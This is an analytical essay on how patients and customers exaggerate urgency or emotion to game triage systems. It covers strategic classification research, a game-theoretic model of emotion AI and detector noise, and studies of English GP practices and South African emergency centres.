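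Suppose help-desk users think the threshold is equally likely to be 6 or 8. A routine user at 5.5 will exaggerate by half a point to reach 6, since a 50% chance of a slot is worth up to 1 point of exaggeration. An urgent user at 6.5 already has that chance and would have to exaggerate by 1.5 points to be sure of a slot, which isn't worth it. If the threshold is really 6, this uncertainty discourages half of the routine users who would otherwise exaggerate, and 30 urgent users get a slot instead of 19. If it is really 8, the urgent user at 6.5 doesn't exaggerate and misses out, and only 50 urgent users get a slot instead of 75.

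People may also be wrong about what the system rewards. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) describes research by Jonas Görgen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, who found that people try to seem more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them, because they think, rightly or wrongly, that AI values analytical people. The University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* reports that the research covered twelve studies with 13,342 participants, in both real job applications and online experiments. If customers make the same assumption about a support bot, some will hide their distress from a system that gives priority to distress. But the finding may not carry over to complaints, because job applicants don't normally try to sound desperate.

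Even people who know the exact rule often respond to it badly. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 Americans to advise a relative who was applying to college. An AI system would predict the result, and a bar chart accurately showed how much weight it gave each part of the application. Participants had ten hours to divide among the parts. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added 5 points to its score, each of the next four added 2.5, and each hour after that added 1.

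| What the chart showed | Participants who found the best answer |
|---|---|
| Two parts with similar weights | 21 of 27 |
| Four parts with similar weights | 14 of 25 |
| Two parts with unequal weights | 5 of 24 |
| Four parts with unequal weights | 1 of 24 |

Participants tended to spread their time too evenly. With four unequal parts, they gave the most important one about four hours less than they should have, and 18 of the 24 spent time on a part where any time was wasted. When two parts had similar weights, some put too much into whichever had the lower starting score.

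The experiment's task was hypothetical, and participants had one attempt with no feedback, whereas customers who try to get past a bot can see at once whether a trick has worked. A single scale of expressed urgency is also easier to understand than four weighted parts. Participants probably made larger errors than an experienced caller would, perhaps closer to those of somebody who contacts a service once, in an emergency.

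Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that such mistakes can hurt the institution, even though people who are bad at gaming do less of it. Qualified people make these mistakes too. They may stop short of the threshold, go further than they need to, or give up when they could have succeeded.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds such behaviour into the model with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. In this version, people feel losses more strongly than gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and overrate small chances. A rule designed for rational people may then reject qualified people by guarding against gaming that never happens (over-defence), or fail to stop people who game it more than is rational (under-defence).

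Lv and colleagues tested the two models on human responses to a hiring task and a medical task from a later version of the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues. Classifiers designed for rational people were right 68.4% of the time on the hiring data and 71.9% on the medical data. Those based on prospect theory reached 79.8% and 78.3%, and they better predicted how people would change their features. Part of this advantage may come from flexibility, since the prospect-theory model has four extra parameters to fit to people's choices.

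The help desk example shows how much these departures could matter. The table below gives the number of urgent users who get a slot under different assumptions about users. In the last row, the cost of exaggerating feels 2.25 times as large to users as it really is, which is the default strength of loss aversion in Lv and colleagues' experiments. Loss aversion is only one part of their model.

| How users behave | Threshold of 6 | Threshold of 8 |
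|---|---|---|
| Nobody exaggerates | 75 | 25 |
| Everyone follows the standard model | about 19 | 75 |
| Everyone thinks the threshold is half a point lower than it is | 75 | 25 |
| Everyone thinks the threshold is half a point higher than it is | about 23 | 62 or 63 |
| Exaggerating feels 2.25 times as costly | about 32 | about 47 |

In the third row, users who aim for 5.5 when the threshold is 6 all fail, and the desk serves the same people it would have served if everyone had been honest. At a threshold of 8, the same small mistake shuts out 50 urgent users. A desk that raises its threshold to keep out exaggerators therefore relies on people in real need to exaggerate by enough to pass. Real users would be a mixture of these types, and many would add a safety margin, so the true effect would be less extreme.

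Researchers don't yet know which row is closest to reality. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) compared the standard model with responses generated by language models, and they call the standard model's fit with real behaviour an open question. Customers who let a language model write their complaints may behave more as the standard model predicts than those who write their own, but nobody seems to have tested this in triage.

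### Costs and motives that the institution cannot see

To raise the threshold by the right amount, the help desk has to know the cost of exaggeration. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.5 per point, it is worthwhile for users to exaggerate by up to 4 points, and the desk needs a threshold of 10, the top of the scale, to keep out routine users. If a language model lowers the cost to 0.25, no threshold keeps them out. Even at 10, 600 routine users pass along with all 100 urgent ones, and about 11 urgent users get a slot, which is little better than if the desk picked requests at random.

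People also differ in how far they can change their features. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, study an institution that doesn't know each person's limit and has to learn a good rule from experience. Suppose it has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is perfect. If nobody games the system, it can decide each case by majority vote among the rules that have been right so far. Each wrong decision then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so it finds the perfect rule within about ten mistakes.

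Gaming can make learning much slower, because the institution sees only how people respond to the rule it is using, not how they would have responded to another. Shao and colleagues show that fast learning is still possible if the institution sees each person's original features before it chooses a rule, and if people can change those features in any way within a personal limit. With less regular kinds of gaming, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules, which here means hundreds instead of ten. They also cite an earlier proof by Ahmadi and colleagues that the same can happen when the institution sees only the altered features, even if it knows each person's limit.

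Triage systems are usually in that last position, since they receive only what people choose to express. They also don't meet Shao and colleagues' assumption that the institution learns the right answer after every decision. A help desk seldom finds out whether the people it turned away needed help.

People also differ in how much they want what the institution offers. Sundaram and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. People who could work from home or had paid leave wanted to be tested, while some people on low incomes without leave preferred to avoid a test because they feared losing their wages. In their model, each person assigns acceptance a value, which is negative for those who would rather be rejected. Both kinds of people change their features if getting the result they prefer matters more to them than the burden of making the change, so someone who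 doesn't want a test may hide symptoms.

Exaggeration can help or hurt a triage system, depending on how much urgent users value a slot. If a slot is worth 4 to urgent users and 2 to routine ones, a threshold of 8 lets in all 100 urgent users and no routine ones, because even the calmest urgent users want help enough to make the effort. Exaggeration is then a useful signal, since the people who need help most will do the most to get it. But if urgent users value a slot at only 1, perhaps because they fear a hospital stay or a visit from the police, the same threshold lets in just 50 of them. Crisis lines and health services probably see both kinds of urgent users, and a system that measures only expressed urgency can't distinguish someone who is afraid to ask from someone who is fine.

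### Gaming and improvement

Some people respond to a rule by developing the qualities it is meant to select for. A student who learns that a college looks at grades can cheat or study. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who choose between cheating and real improvement, and ask how an institution can steer them towards improvement. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) account for how work on one feature can change others, and ask when people will put their effort where the institution wants it.

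Research on rules that encourage real improvement has little to offer triage. Colleges and lenders select for good qualities, so everyone gains when applicants acquire more of them, but triage is meant to select people who are in trouble. The only way to truly qualify for faster help is to be worse off, for example by letting a leak spread to the flat below or putting off treatment until you are seriously ill. A rule that encouraged this would do more harm than one that encouraged angry emails. Distress is also usually a result of need, so a customer who works on sounding distressed doesn't need help any more than before.

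Customers can do useful work, such as looking up the order number, attaching a photograph of the damage or trying the obvious fix first. This makes a request easier to judge or quicker to solve, and a company can reasonably reward it, although it doesn't increase the customer's need.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) distinguishes gaming a system from improving and from correcting the system's mistakes. Under its definition, people game a system when they make a change that affects the decision and is worth the trouble to them, but neither improves their true eligibility nor reflects it better. Translating a real need into words the system recognises therefore counts as correcting a mistake, because the new message reflects the need better than the old one.

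The 50 urgent users who exaggerate to reach a threshold of 8 are harder to classify. They do need a person, and the system would have refused them if they had been honest. They are correcting a mistake the help desk made when it raised the threshold to keep other people out.

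## When detected emotion sets the priority

With a fixed threshold, exaggeration helps only the customers it pushes past that threshold. A support system can also scale its response to emotion, for example by shortening the reply deadline or increasing the compensation as a customer sounds more upset. Every customer then gains a little by sounding slightly more upset, however calm or angry they actually are.

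In *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users*, Yu, Xue and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out when and how strongly a company should reward emotion in this way. Emotion AI is software that detects people's feelings from what they write, how they speak or how they look. The conclusions attributed to the article below come from its published summaries. The formulas come from an earlier version of the model, so some details may differ from the final one.

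### Why anger is a muddled signal

The model builds on *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019). *Muddled Information* studies people who differ in their natural action, meaning what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability. An observer sees only the final action, which reflects both.

Suppose two customers send equally furious messages, and both score 6 for anger. Without exaggerating, one would have scored 5 and the other 3. The company wants to do more for the first customer but can't tell them apart.

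The company loses information because people differ in their ability to game the system. If everyone had the same ability, they would all exaggerate by the same amount, and the company could subtract that amount, however large it was.

Frankel and Kartik find that as people gain more from a higher score, or can raise it more easily, their behaviour reveals more about how well they can game the score and less about how they would act without that incentive. They also find that behaviour can become less informative to existing observers when more people can see it. For instance, a customer who complains on social media may be trying to impress followers as well as the company, which makes the post a worse guide to how upset the customer is.

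### How much a customer exaggerates

The emotion model uses these quantities:

- η (eta) is natural intensity, the model's term for a customer's natural expression of negative emotion.
- γ (gamma) is gaming ability. The higher it is, the less it costs the customer to exaggerate.
- x is the intensity the customer actually expresses.
- s is the stakes, meaning how much the customer values each unit of help. To keep the formulas short, m stands for s/2.

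The company announces a linear policy,

Y = βx + β₀,

where Y is the amount of help a customer gets. β (beta) is the extra help for each extra point of expressed emotion, and β₀ is a fixed amount that everyone gets. If β is 0, the company ignores emotion. If β is 1, it takes emotion at face value.

A customer who exaggerates pays a cost of (x − η)²/γ, which could be effort, embarrassment or guilt. The square means that each further point of exaggeration is harder than the last. The customer therefore chooses x to maximise

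s(βx + β₀) − (x − η)²/γ.

One more point of expressed emotion is worth sβ, and costs 2(x − η)/γ at the margin. The customer stops exaggerating when the two are equal, so

x = η + mβγ.

The amount of exaggeration, mβγ, grows with the stakes (m), the company's policy (β) and the customer's gaming ability (γ), but doesn't depend on how upset the customer is. If the company halves β, everyone exaggerates half as much. In the earlier example, with m = 1 and β = 1, the two angry customers had gaming abilities of 1 and 3. At β = 0.5 they would score 5.5 and 4.5, and the company could again tell which was more upset.

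### What it costs the company

The company wants the help each customer gets, Y, to match that customer's natural intensity, η. When it gives too much or too little, it loses (Y − η)², which Yu calls misallocation loss.

The detector measures x with random error, giving x + e, where e has variance σₑ². If the detector scores everyone half a point too high, the company can correct this by lowering β₀, so a consistent bias does no harm. The company can't correct random errors this way, and it amplifies them when it raises β.

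Expressing strong emotion can also do harm directly. A furious public review may put off other customers, and in an online community for people with depression, one member's exaggerated despair can make others feel worse. In the model, this spillover loss is λx², where λ (lambda) is the importance of spillover relative to misallocation. For a private phone call, λ could be close to 0.

The company sets β₀ so that the average amount of help equals the average natural intensity. If natural intensity and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the expected loss is then

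(1 − β)² Var(η) + m²β⁴ Var(γ) + β²σₑ² + λE[x²],

where Var means variance and E means the average. The first term is the cost of treating people too much alike, which vanishes when β is 1. The second is the cost of gaming. It rises very quickly because β acts twice, once when it encourages people to exaggerate and again when it turns their exaggeration into help. The third is the cost of noise, and the last is spillover.

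### When emotion is worth using at all

To see whether the company should use emotion, start from β = 0 and raise it slightly. The cost of treating people alike falls at a rate of 2Var(η). The costs of gaming and noise contain β⁴ and β², so they barely change at first. Spillover does change, at a rate of 2λm·E[ηγ], because even a small reward makes everyone angrier. Using emotion is therefore worthwhile if λ is below

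λ₀ = Var(η) / (m·E[ηγ]).

In an invented example, the average natural intensity is 2, the average gaming ability is 1, Var(η) is 1, m is 1, and the two traits are uncorrelated, so E[ηγ] is 2 and the threshold λ₀ is 0.5. If the variance of gaming ability is also 1 and the detector is perfect, the best β is 0.59 with no spillover, 0.30 when λ is 0.25, and 0 once λ reaches 0.5. Doubling the stakes would halve the threshold. Emotion is therefore least useful in public disputes over something customers badly want, where a company may feel most pressure to respond to it. If the most upset customers are also much the best at gaming, emotion can still be worth using when λ is somewhat above the threshold.

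λ₀ doesn't depend on the detector's noise. According to the published abstract of *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users*, emotion AI is likewise valuable when spillover is negligible compared with misallocation, "regardless of algorithmic noise and gaming behavior". But "valuable" here means only better than giving every customer the same help, and in the earlier version of the model, the detector is practically free to run. With the numbers above and no spillover, a very poor detector with a noise variance of 10 would still be worth using, but the best β would be about 0.09 and the company's loss would fall by only 9%. The cost of installing and maintaining the software could easily exceed that.

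### Why companies should usually discount emotion

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much a decision-maker should discount a signal that people can manipulate. Their model has no detector noise and no spillover. In their main numerical example, m and both variances are 1, and the two traits are uncorrelated. The loss is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

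A company that takes emotion at face value (β = 1) has a loss of 1, the same as one that ignores it (β = 0), because customers exaggerate enough to cancel all the benefit of telling them apart. The best β is about 0.59, which cuts the loss to 0.29.

This is a stronger discount than the company's own data would support. Suppose the company uses a β of 0.59, collects the resulting messages, and somehow learns how upset each customer really was. A standard regression on these data would give a β of about 0.74. That value best fits the existing messages, but if the company adopted it, customers would exaggerate more in response to the higher reward, and the estimate would be out of date. Frankel and Kartik call a policy a fixed point when a regression on the data it produces gives the same policy back. Here the fixed point is a β of about 0.68, with a loss of 0.32.

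At the fixed point, the company is already making the best use of its data, and small departures from the best choice hardly matter, so cutting β slightly does almost no harm. But the cut makes every customer exaggerate less, which improves the data straight away. The company gains by cutting β until the two effects balance.

To keep this gain, the company has to resist making full use of the information it has. A manager at β = 0.59 can see that angrier customers deserve more help than they are getting, and will be tempted to give it. If customers expect the manager to give in, they will exaggerate more. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition can create the same pressure, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to other banks.

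The right discount depends on how easy the signal is to game. In the same example, halving the stakes raises the best β to 0.77, and doubling them lowers it to 0.42. Greater differences in gaming ability also lower the best β. Language models could raise or lower it. If they made everyone equally good at writing angry messages, companies could subtract the exaggeration and trust the rest. If only some customers used them, the gap in gaming ability might widen, and companies should then trust anger less.

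### When a company should overreact to emotion

Discounting detected emotion is always right when how intensely customers naturally express emotion is unrelated to how well they can game the system, or when the two rise together. It can be wrong when the calmest customers are the best at exaggerating.

Suppose m is 0.5, a calm customer has a natural intensity of 2 and a gaming ability of 2, and a distressed customer has a natural intensity of 6 and a gaming ability of 1. If the company takes emotion at face value, they express intensities of 3 and 6.5. The gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 3.5 because the calm customer exaggerates more. The company can restore the 4-point gap by multiplying expressed intensity by a β of about 1.17. The customers then express 3.17 and 6.59, and after the company adjusts β₀, each gets exactly the right amount of help.

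With many customers, perfect correction is no longer possible, but a β above 1 can still be best. Without noise or spillover, Frankel and Kartik show that this happens when

2m × SD(γ) / SD(η) < −ρ,

where SD is the standard deviation and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two traits. The correlation must be negative, and gaming must be weak compared with the natural differences between people. Noise and spillover make the condition harder to meet.

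This is a strange policy to recommend to a company. The company would have to provoke everyone into exaggerating more to tell them apart, which Yu describes as a "rat race". It would also have to know how the ability to game the system varies with distress. People in great distress may find it harder to compose a persuasive complaint, which would make the correlation negative, but they may also have less to hide and more practice at complaining. A company that guessed wrong would reward the people best at exaggerating even more than if it had taken emotion at face value.

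### Who pays for the exaggeration

So far we have counted only the company's loss, but exaggerating also burdens customers with effort and discomfort. At the level of exaggeration they choose, this burden averages m²β²μγ, where μγ is the average gaming ability. People who find exaggeration easier bear a larger total burden because they exaggerate so much more.

Customers as a group get nothing in return. However much they exaggerate, the company adjusts β₀ to keep the average amount of help the same. Individual customers can still win or lose. Compared with a policy that ignores emotion, a customer gains

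2mβ(η − μη) + m²β²(γ − 2μγ),

where μη is the average natural intensity. Suppose m is 1, β is 0.59 and the average gaming ability is 1. A customer of average intensity comes out ahead only with a gaming ability above 2, twice the average. A customer who can hardly exaggerate at all comes out ahead only if they are naturally at least 0.59 points more upset than average. Someone half a point more upset than average, who is too honest or inarticulate to exaggerate, would have been better off if the company had paid no attention to emotion. The company has lowered everyone's fixed amount to allow for exaggeration that this customer never attempted.

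A company that ignores the burden on its customers will set β too high from society's point of view, because each increase adds to a burden that the company doesn't share. The published article calls for regulation of emotion-driven allocation on this basis. The argument is weaker if customers who resent having to perform take their business elsewhere, since the company then bears part of the burden.

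### Why a worse detector can be better

*When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* finds that "a stronger AI is not always socially desirable". When the detector is noisy, the company trusts it less and lowers β, so customers exaggerate less. If customers gain more from this than the company loses, society is better off.

Frankel and Kartik's example can show how this works with some invented additions. Give the detector a noise variance of 0.5, so that the company's loss becomes

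(1 − β)² + β⁴ + 0.5β².

The best β falls from 0.59 to 0.5, and the company's loss rises from 0.29 to 0.44. The total loss also includes the customers' loss, β²μγ. Adding the two assumes that a unit of the company's loss matters as much as a unit of the customers' loss.

| What the company does | Company's loss | Total loss if mean gaming ability is 1 | Total loss if it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores emotion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
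| Uses a perfect detector, with the β that suits it best (0.59) | 0.29 | 0.64 | 1.33 |
| Uses the noisy detector, with the β that suits it best (0.5) | 0.44 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| Uses a perfect detector, with β held to 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| Uses a perfect detector, with the β that minimises the total loss | 0.36 or 0.58 | 0.54 (β = 0.42) | 0.75 (β = 0.24) |

Noise raises the total loss when the mean gaming ability is 1, but lowers it from 1.33 to 1.19 when the mean is 3. The effect changes direction at a mean of about 1.5. In general, a little noise helps society if the company's loss changes little near its best β, because the company then responds by cutting β a lot. Noise also helps more when the stakes are high, because customers waste more effort that could be saved.

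The table also gives only limited support for using a weak detector. Holding β to 0.5 with a perfect detector reduces exaggeration as much as the noise does, without adding any errors. When the mean gaming ability is 3, the noisy detector is still worse than ignoring emotion. It beats both the perfect detector and ignoring emotion only when the mean is between about 1.5 and 2.25, and even there a cap on β would do better. Noise may still be useful if regulators can limit a detector's quality or its access to data but can't check how much weight a company gives to the result.

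Coverage of the research has turned this into advice for companies. The Daily Upside's *Why Customer Service Needs Less Emotionally Savvy AI* quotes Yu as saying that weak AI can be "a natural regulator" of emotional interactions. Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?*, published by Yu's business school, says noise may make a system harder to game and discourage customers from trying. But in the earlier version of the model, noise always makes the company worse off, so a company concerned only with its own results would have no reason to buy a weaker detector.

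Noise alone doesn't discourage customers from exaggerating, either. The formula for exaggeration, x = η + mβγ, doesn't contain the detector's error, because customers still expect each extra point of anger to get them β more help on average. If the company in the example installed the noisy detector but kept β at 0.59, customers would exaggerate as much as before, and the company's loss would rise to 0.46. Real customers might give up on a system that seemed random, but the model doesn't include that effect.

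The article also considers companies that use emotion AI to monitor employees, who may fake their feelings too. According to its abstract, noise can increase the company's profit in this case.

### Software or staff

Yu and colleagues also ask when a company should let software respond to emotion and when it should leave that to employees. In the earlier version of the model, employees read a customer's expressed emotion perfectly but apply the company's policy inconsistently. Some are moved by an angry message and give too much, while others feel abused and give too little. Angry messages also distress employees and make them more likely to quit.

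These costs all rise with the square of expressed emotion, while the cost of the software's errors stays at β²σₑ² however angry customers are. The software therefore does better when customers are very angry, the stakes are high, or people exaggerate a lot. With the averages used earlier (a natural intensity of 2 and a gaming ability of 1, with m and both variances at 1), the software is sure to do at least as well as staff if its noise variance is no more than 11 times the staff's combined cost per unit of squared emotion.

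This comparison overrates employees by assuming that their over- and under-reactions to anger cancel out. People often misread tone, and their reactions to anger can differ systematically, as Glikson and colleagues found in Israel and Singapore. The comparison also underrates employees, because in the model they only convert a level of anger into an amount of help. They can't look up the account, ask a question or notice inconsistencies in the customer's story. Those abilities are the main reason for sending a request to a person, so the result applies to software that reads tone before a person takes over, but has little bearing on software that replaces the person. Texas McCombs reports that the study's overall recommendation is a similar division of labour, with AI the first to deal with angry customers and people stepping in when a case needs more judgement.

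### How well the assumptions fit triage

The model's results depend on companies using linear policies. These are plausible for compensation, where an angrier customer can get a slightly larger refund, but escalation is often all or nothing, so only people just below the threshold have a reason to exaggerate. In slides for a talk on *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2020) say that nonlinear rules can typically do better, but they defend linear rules as simple and easier to verify and commit to. Noise may also have a different effect when decisions are all or nothing. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg, who argue that some randomness can make yes-or-no decisions more accurate and reduce the burden of manipulation.

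Another limitation of the emotion model is that it assumes customers can always sound angrier, while real detectors have a maximum score. If enough people reach it, the company can't tell them apart, even when everyone is equally good at gaming the detector because they use the same writing software. Easy exaggeration is therefore a bigger problem on a scale from 0 to 10 than the model suggests. Frankel and Kartik show in a simple model that giving the signal less weight helps here too.

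The model also assumes that detection noise doesn't depend on who the person is. A company can then correct the average error for everyone by adjusting β₀. But if the detector underrates the distress of people who write in a particular dialect, one adjustment can't be right for both them and everyone else.

In the model, help has no fixed limit. The company keeps the average under control, but it can always give one more customer a little extra, whereas a help desk with 75 slots cannot. Discounting the signal also has no effect at a desk that ranks customers by anger alone, because multiplying every score by 0.59 leaves the order of the queue unchanged. Customers still have the same reason to exaggerate. Discounting can change the order only if the desk also ranks requests by other things, such as waiting time or the number of failed payments, and gives anger less weight relative to those.

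Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) extends the approach to several features at once. People distort each feature in proportion to their ability to distort it. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a decision-maker should discount the most manipulable features most. Their example is a credit score, which should rely more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their credit they are using, if the history is harder to manipulate.

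The company also has to know a lot about its customers, including how much their ability to game the system varies and whether the calmest are the best at faking emotion. Nobody has measured these things for a real support desk. In the model, customers exaggerate whenever emotion is rewarded, but participants in *Chatbots in Disguise* who knew they were talking to a chatbot showed no significant strategic behaviour. If many customers never exaggerate and others do so freely, gaming ability could vary widely even though the average is low.

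The model's most important assumption for triage is that help should match natural intensity. That makes sense if the company wants to compensate people for being upset, but a triage system is supposed to respond to true need, and a calm person may need help more than a furious one. Suppose, in Frankel and Kartik's example, that true need also has a variance of 1, has a correlation of only 0.5 with natural intensity, and is unrelated to gaming ability. The best β then falls from 0.59 to about 0.39, and using emotion reduces the loss by 21% instead of 71%. Even if nobody exaggerated, using emotion would reduce the loss by only 25%.

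## How clinical staff respond to exaggerated symptoms

A patient who exaggerates on an online form usually has to convince a person as well. In most clinics a doctor, nurse or receptionist reads the request and can check the patient's record, phone back or arrange an examination. The employees in the emotion model had none of these options, and real staff often lack the time to use them. Some treat the patient anyway, and some learn to take alarming messages less seriously.

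### How doctors decode online requests

For *Choreographing Triage* (2026), Brenman, Spitters and colleagues followed patients' requests through three general practices in England. Between 2022 and 2024 they spent about 600 hours observing staff, often with one researcher at reception and another beside the triaging doctor. They also interviewed staff and patients. At the practice they call Metro, every request went to a doctor's inbox, and one doctor could deal with more than 300 in a day, which over ten hours would be more than one every two minutes.

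Some patients had worked out how to get that doctor's attention. One ignored the questions on the form and filled every box with "I NEED TO SEE SOMEONE". Others had learned that phrases such as "severe mental illness" and "complex patient", or a well-chosen photo, could get them an urgent or face-to-face appointment. Not all of this is exaggeration, since a person with several long-term illnesses who writes "complex patient" may be describing a real need in the practice's own terms.

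The doctors knew that patients did this and tried to decode what they wrote. One read a graphic description of vomiting blood, which can be an emergency, as "testing the boundaries" of whether a doctor would call back. Brenman and colleagues don't say whether that patient was ill, so readers can't tell if the doctor guessed right.

Patients could not reply to a decision through the same system unless the doctor allowed it. This safety feature prevented messages from sitting unread in old conversations. But it gave patients only one message to make their case, which probably encouraged them to use the strongest words they had.

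Written requests are also easier to refuse. When a mother who suspected her child had autism asked one doctor for an assessment, he texted back that she should go through the school first. He told the researchers that "the distance can be helpful", because it is much harder to turn away a distressed person face to face. Kim and colleagues found that people expect to feel less guilty about cheating a machine, and doctors may feel less guilty about refusing a message. Being able to refuse more easily helps a practice resist exaggeration, but it also makes it easier to turn away patients who need care.

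Patients who came in person had more room to negotiate. At one practice, an older man with little English gave up explaining his problem and repeated the name of a care coordinator from his home country. She knew his medical history and arranged an immediate appointment. Repeating her name worked because she already understood his needs, whereas "I need to see someone" gave the doctor nothing to check.

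One of the three practices, Green Park, had used a questionnaire that automatically flagged worrying answers and could send a patient to an emergency department before anyone at the practice saw the request. The practice replaced it with a free-text form because patients and staff disliked its long list of questions. One doctor was glad to lose the automatic risk warnings, but other staff worried that without them people would use the online form for problems that needed urgent or emergency care.

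The change may also have affected the incentive to exaggerate. A patient who wants to see a GP and overstates their symptoms on a red-flag questionnaire may be sent to A&E instead, so they have a reason to keep their answers just below the red-flag threshold. One patient surveyed in *English general practice in a period of change* (Gage, Herron and colleagues, 2026) complained that an online form always sent them to A&E when this wasn't necessary. Such a patient could easily learn to understate a symptom. Patients who use strong language on a free-text form that a doctor reads don't run this risk.

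Doctors made the triage decisions at two of Brenman's three practices, and receptionists made most of them at the third. The study is therefore better evidence of how people behave around digital forms than of how they behave towards AI. *Bugbears in the Waiting Room*, a study of eight other English practices, describes a similar arrangement, in which receptionists reviewed a request when a digital assessment found that the patient needed an appointment. Brenman's practices were also well staffed and coping with demand, and doctors elsewhere may have even less time to interpret what patients write.

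Software will soon make more of these decisions. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI in the NHS App will direct patients in England to a GP, a pharmacy or A&E, starting with 200,000 people in the first year and reaching all users by April 2028. Even if the AI makes no errors, a patient it sends to a pharmacy may never reach the doctor who would have picked up what the patient didn't say outright.

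### Why doctors give in

Emergency staff in South Africa know that some patients exaggerate, and often treat them anyway. Pather, Mash and van Hoving (2025) interviewed 20 senior doctors from 15 hospitals and health centres for *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*. Nurses there triage patients using a national scale that gives each patient a colour. The table below compares the target waits with one hospital doctor's estimate of the actual waits.

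| Colour | Example of a sign | Target wait | Estimated wait at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Chest pain | 10 minutes | 2 to 4 hours |
| Yellow | Abdominal pain | 1 hour | about 6 hours |
| Green | None of the listed signs | 4 hours | often 16 hours or more |

Some patients at one hospital had learned to mention collapse, chest pain, palpitations or shortness of breath, which moved them from the green triage category to yellow or orange. Moving from green to orange could shorten a patient's wait by 12 hours or more.

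The scale also uses measurements such as heart rate and temperature, which are hard to fake. But it counts mobility and level of consciousness too, which are easier to act out. One doctor described patients who arrived slumped in a wheelchair, unwilling to talk, then got up and sat in an ordinary chair as soon as the nurse finished triage.

*Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response in out-of-hours telephone consultations* notes that people who answer medical phone lines favour physical problems and rarely record how callers see their own illness. A caller who realised this might do better to name a symptom than to sound frightened, whereas sounding frightened works better on software that scores emotion.

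In the Western Cape, doctors usually noticed during the consultation that a patient's complaint didn't match their triage colour. By then it was easier to treat the patient than to argue about how urgent the problem was. Some doctors said persuading a non-urgent patient to go elsewhere took longer than seeing them. When one doctor tried to make such patients leave, the nurses objected.

Treating the patient is sensible for the doctor but rewards the exaggeration. The patient has already jumped the queue and faces no penalty if found out. Pather and colleagues warn that seeing non-urgent patients in emergency centres may encourage them to come back, and the same surely applies to patients who got in by naming a false symptom.

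A doctor who refuses to treat an exaggerating patient also gets little of the benefit. Suppose treating the patient takes 10 minutes and refusing takes 15, and that a patient who is treated will return once and exaggerate again, while one who is turned away will not. Refusing takes 5 minutes longer now and saves 10 later. If the same doctor would see the patient next time, refusing saves that doctor time overall. In a centre with ten doctors who are equally likely to see the patient, the doctor who refuses can expect to save only 1 of those 10 minutes, and colleagues save the other 9. Each doctor then has a reason to give in, although all of them would have less work if nobody did.

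Nurses sometimes exaggerated patients' urgency themselves, giving non-urgent patients a yellow or orange label because they knew them, were related to them, or could see that they were upset or had waited a long time. One facility believed that 60% of its yellow patients were really green. That figure doesn't measure how many patients exaggerated, since it also includes nurses' favours and mistakes. The wrong labels may cause further trouble if somebody later uses them to train triage software.

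All of this comes from doctors' accounts. Pather and colleagues didn't interview patients. Some of the patients may have had real chest pain and couldn't be expected to know it would turn out to be harmless.

### How discounting harms honest patients

Staff who have seen many false alarms may start to assume that the next one is false too. Suppose 25 patients a month tell a practice they have an alarming symptom, and 20 of them need urgent care. Then 75 other patients, none of whom needs urgent care, learn to say the same thing. The share of patients reporting the symptom who need urgent care falls from 80% to 20%. The 20 who need it describe their symptoms exactly as before, but a doctor now has good reason to doubt them.

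Even so, the doctor should probably call all 100. If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary call, a call is worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 2%. The doctors in the Western Cape agreed that it was better to overestimate urgency than to underestimate it. But at five minutes each, 100 calls take more than eight hours, while 25 took about two. Making the extra calls delays patients who described their problems in milder terms, but skipping them would delay patients who really have the alarming symptom.

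Staff who discount strong words also risk mistaking a patient's knowledge or past experience for gaming. Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues (2026) report in *Correction*, an addition to their review of telephone triage, that callers interpret their symptoms in the light of knowledge and previous experience, which affects the words they choose. Someone whose father died of a heart attack may describe indigestion in terms that sound like an attempt to jump the queue.

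Some staff judge a request by who sent it rather than by what it says. At Metro, a woman asked for care about twice a week, and a doctor gave her a later appointment than the next one available, hoping she would learn to manage more on her own. Delays like this remove part of the reward for asking often, and a practice under pressure may need them. But if she becomes seriously ill, she will ask in the same way, and the doctor may make her wait again.

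Staff can learn to discount automated warnings even when nobody exaggerates. For *Unintended consequences of online consultations* (2021), Turner, Morris and colleagues interviewed staff at a practice that used an automated triage algorithm. People who felt low in the middle of the night would fill in the form, and the algorithm would raise a safeguarding alert, a warning that someone might be at risk of harm. The practice manager said it took staff a while to realise that these weren't safeguarding cases. Staff were probably right about most of them, but after enough false alerts they will find it harder to take a real one seriously.

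Practices can also reduce the number of requests by closing the form. *Access to general practice appointments and sustainable change* found that practices switched off their online tools outside office hours, partly for safety and partly to manage demand. Since 1 October 2025, English practices have had to keep a form open for non-urgent requests throughout working hours, which limits when they can close it. The Independent's *GPs raise alarm as patients flag life-threatening symptoms via non-urgent form* reports that patients have used the form for life-threatening conditions, and that more than two thirds of GPs in a poll were worried about patient safety. A doctor who assumes that everything on a non-urgent form is minor, or that anything alarming is exaggerated, will miss some of these conditions.

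### How common exaggeration is

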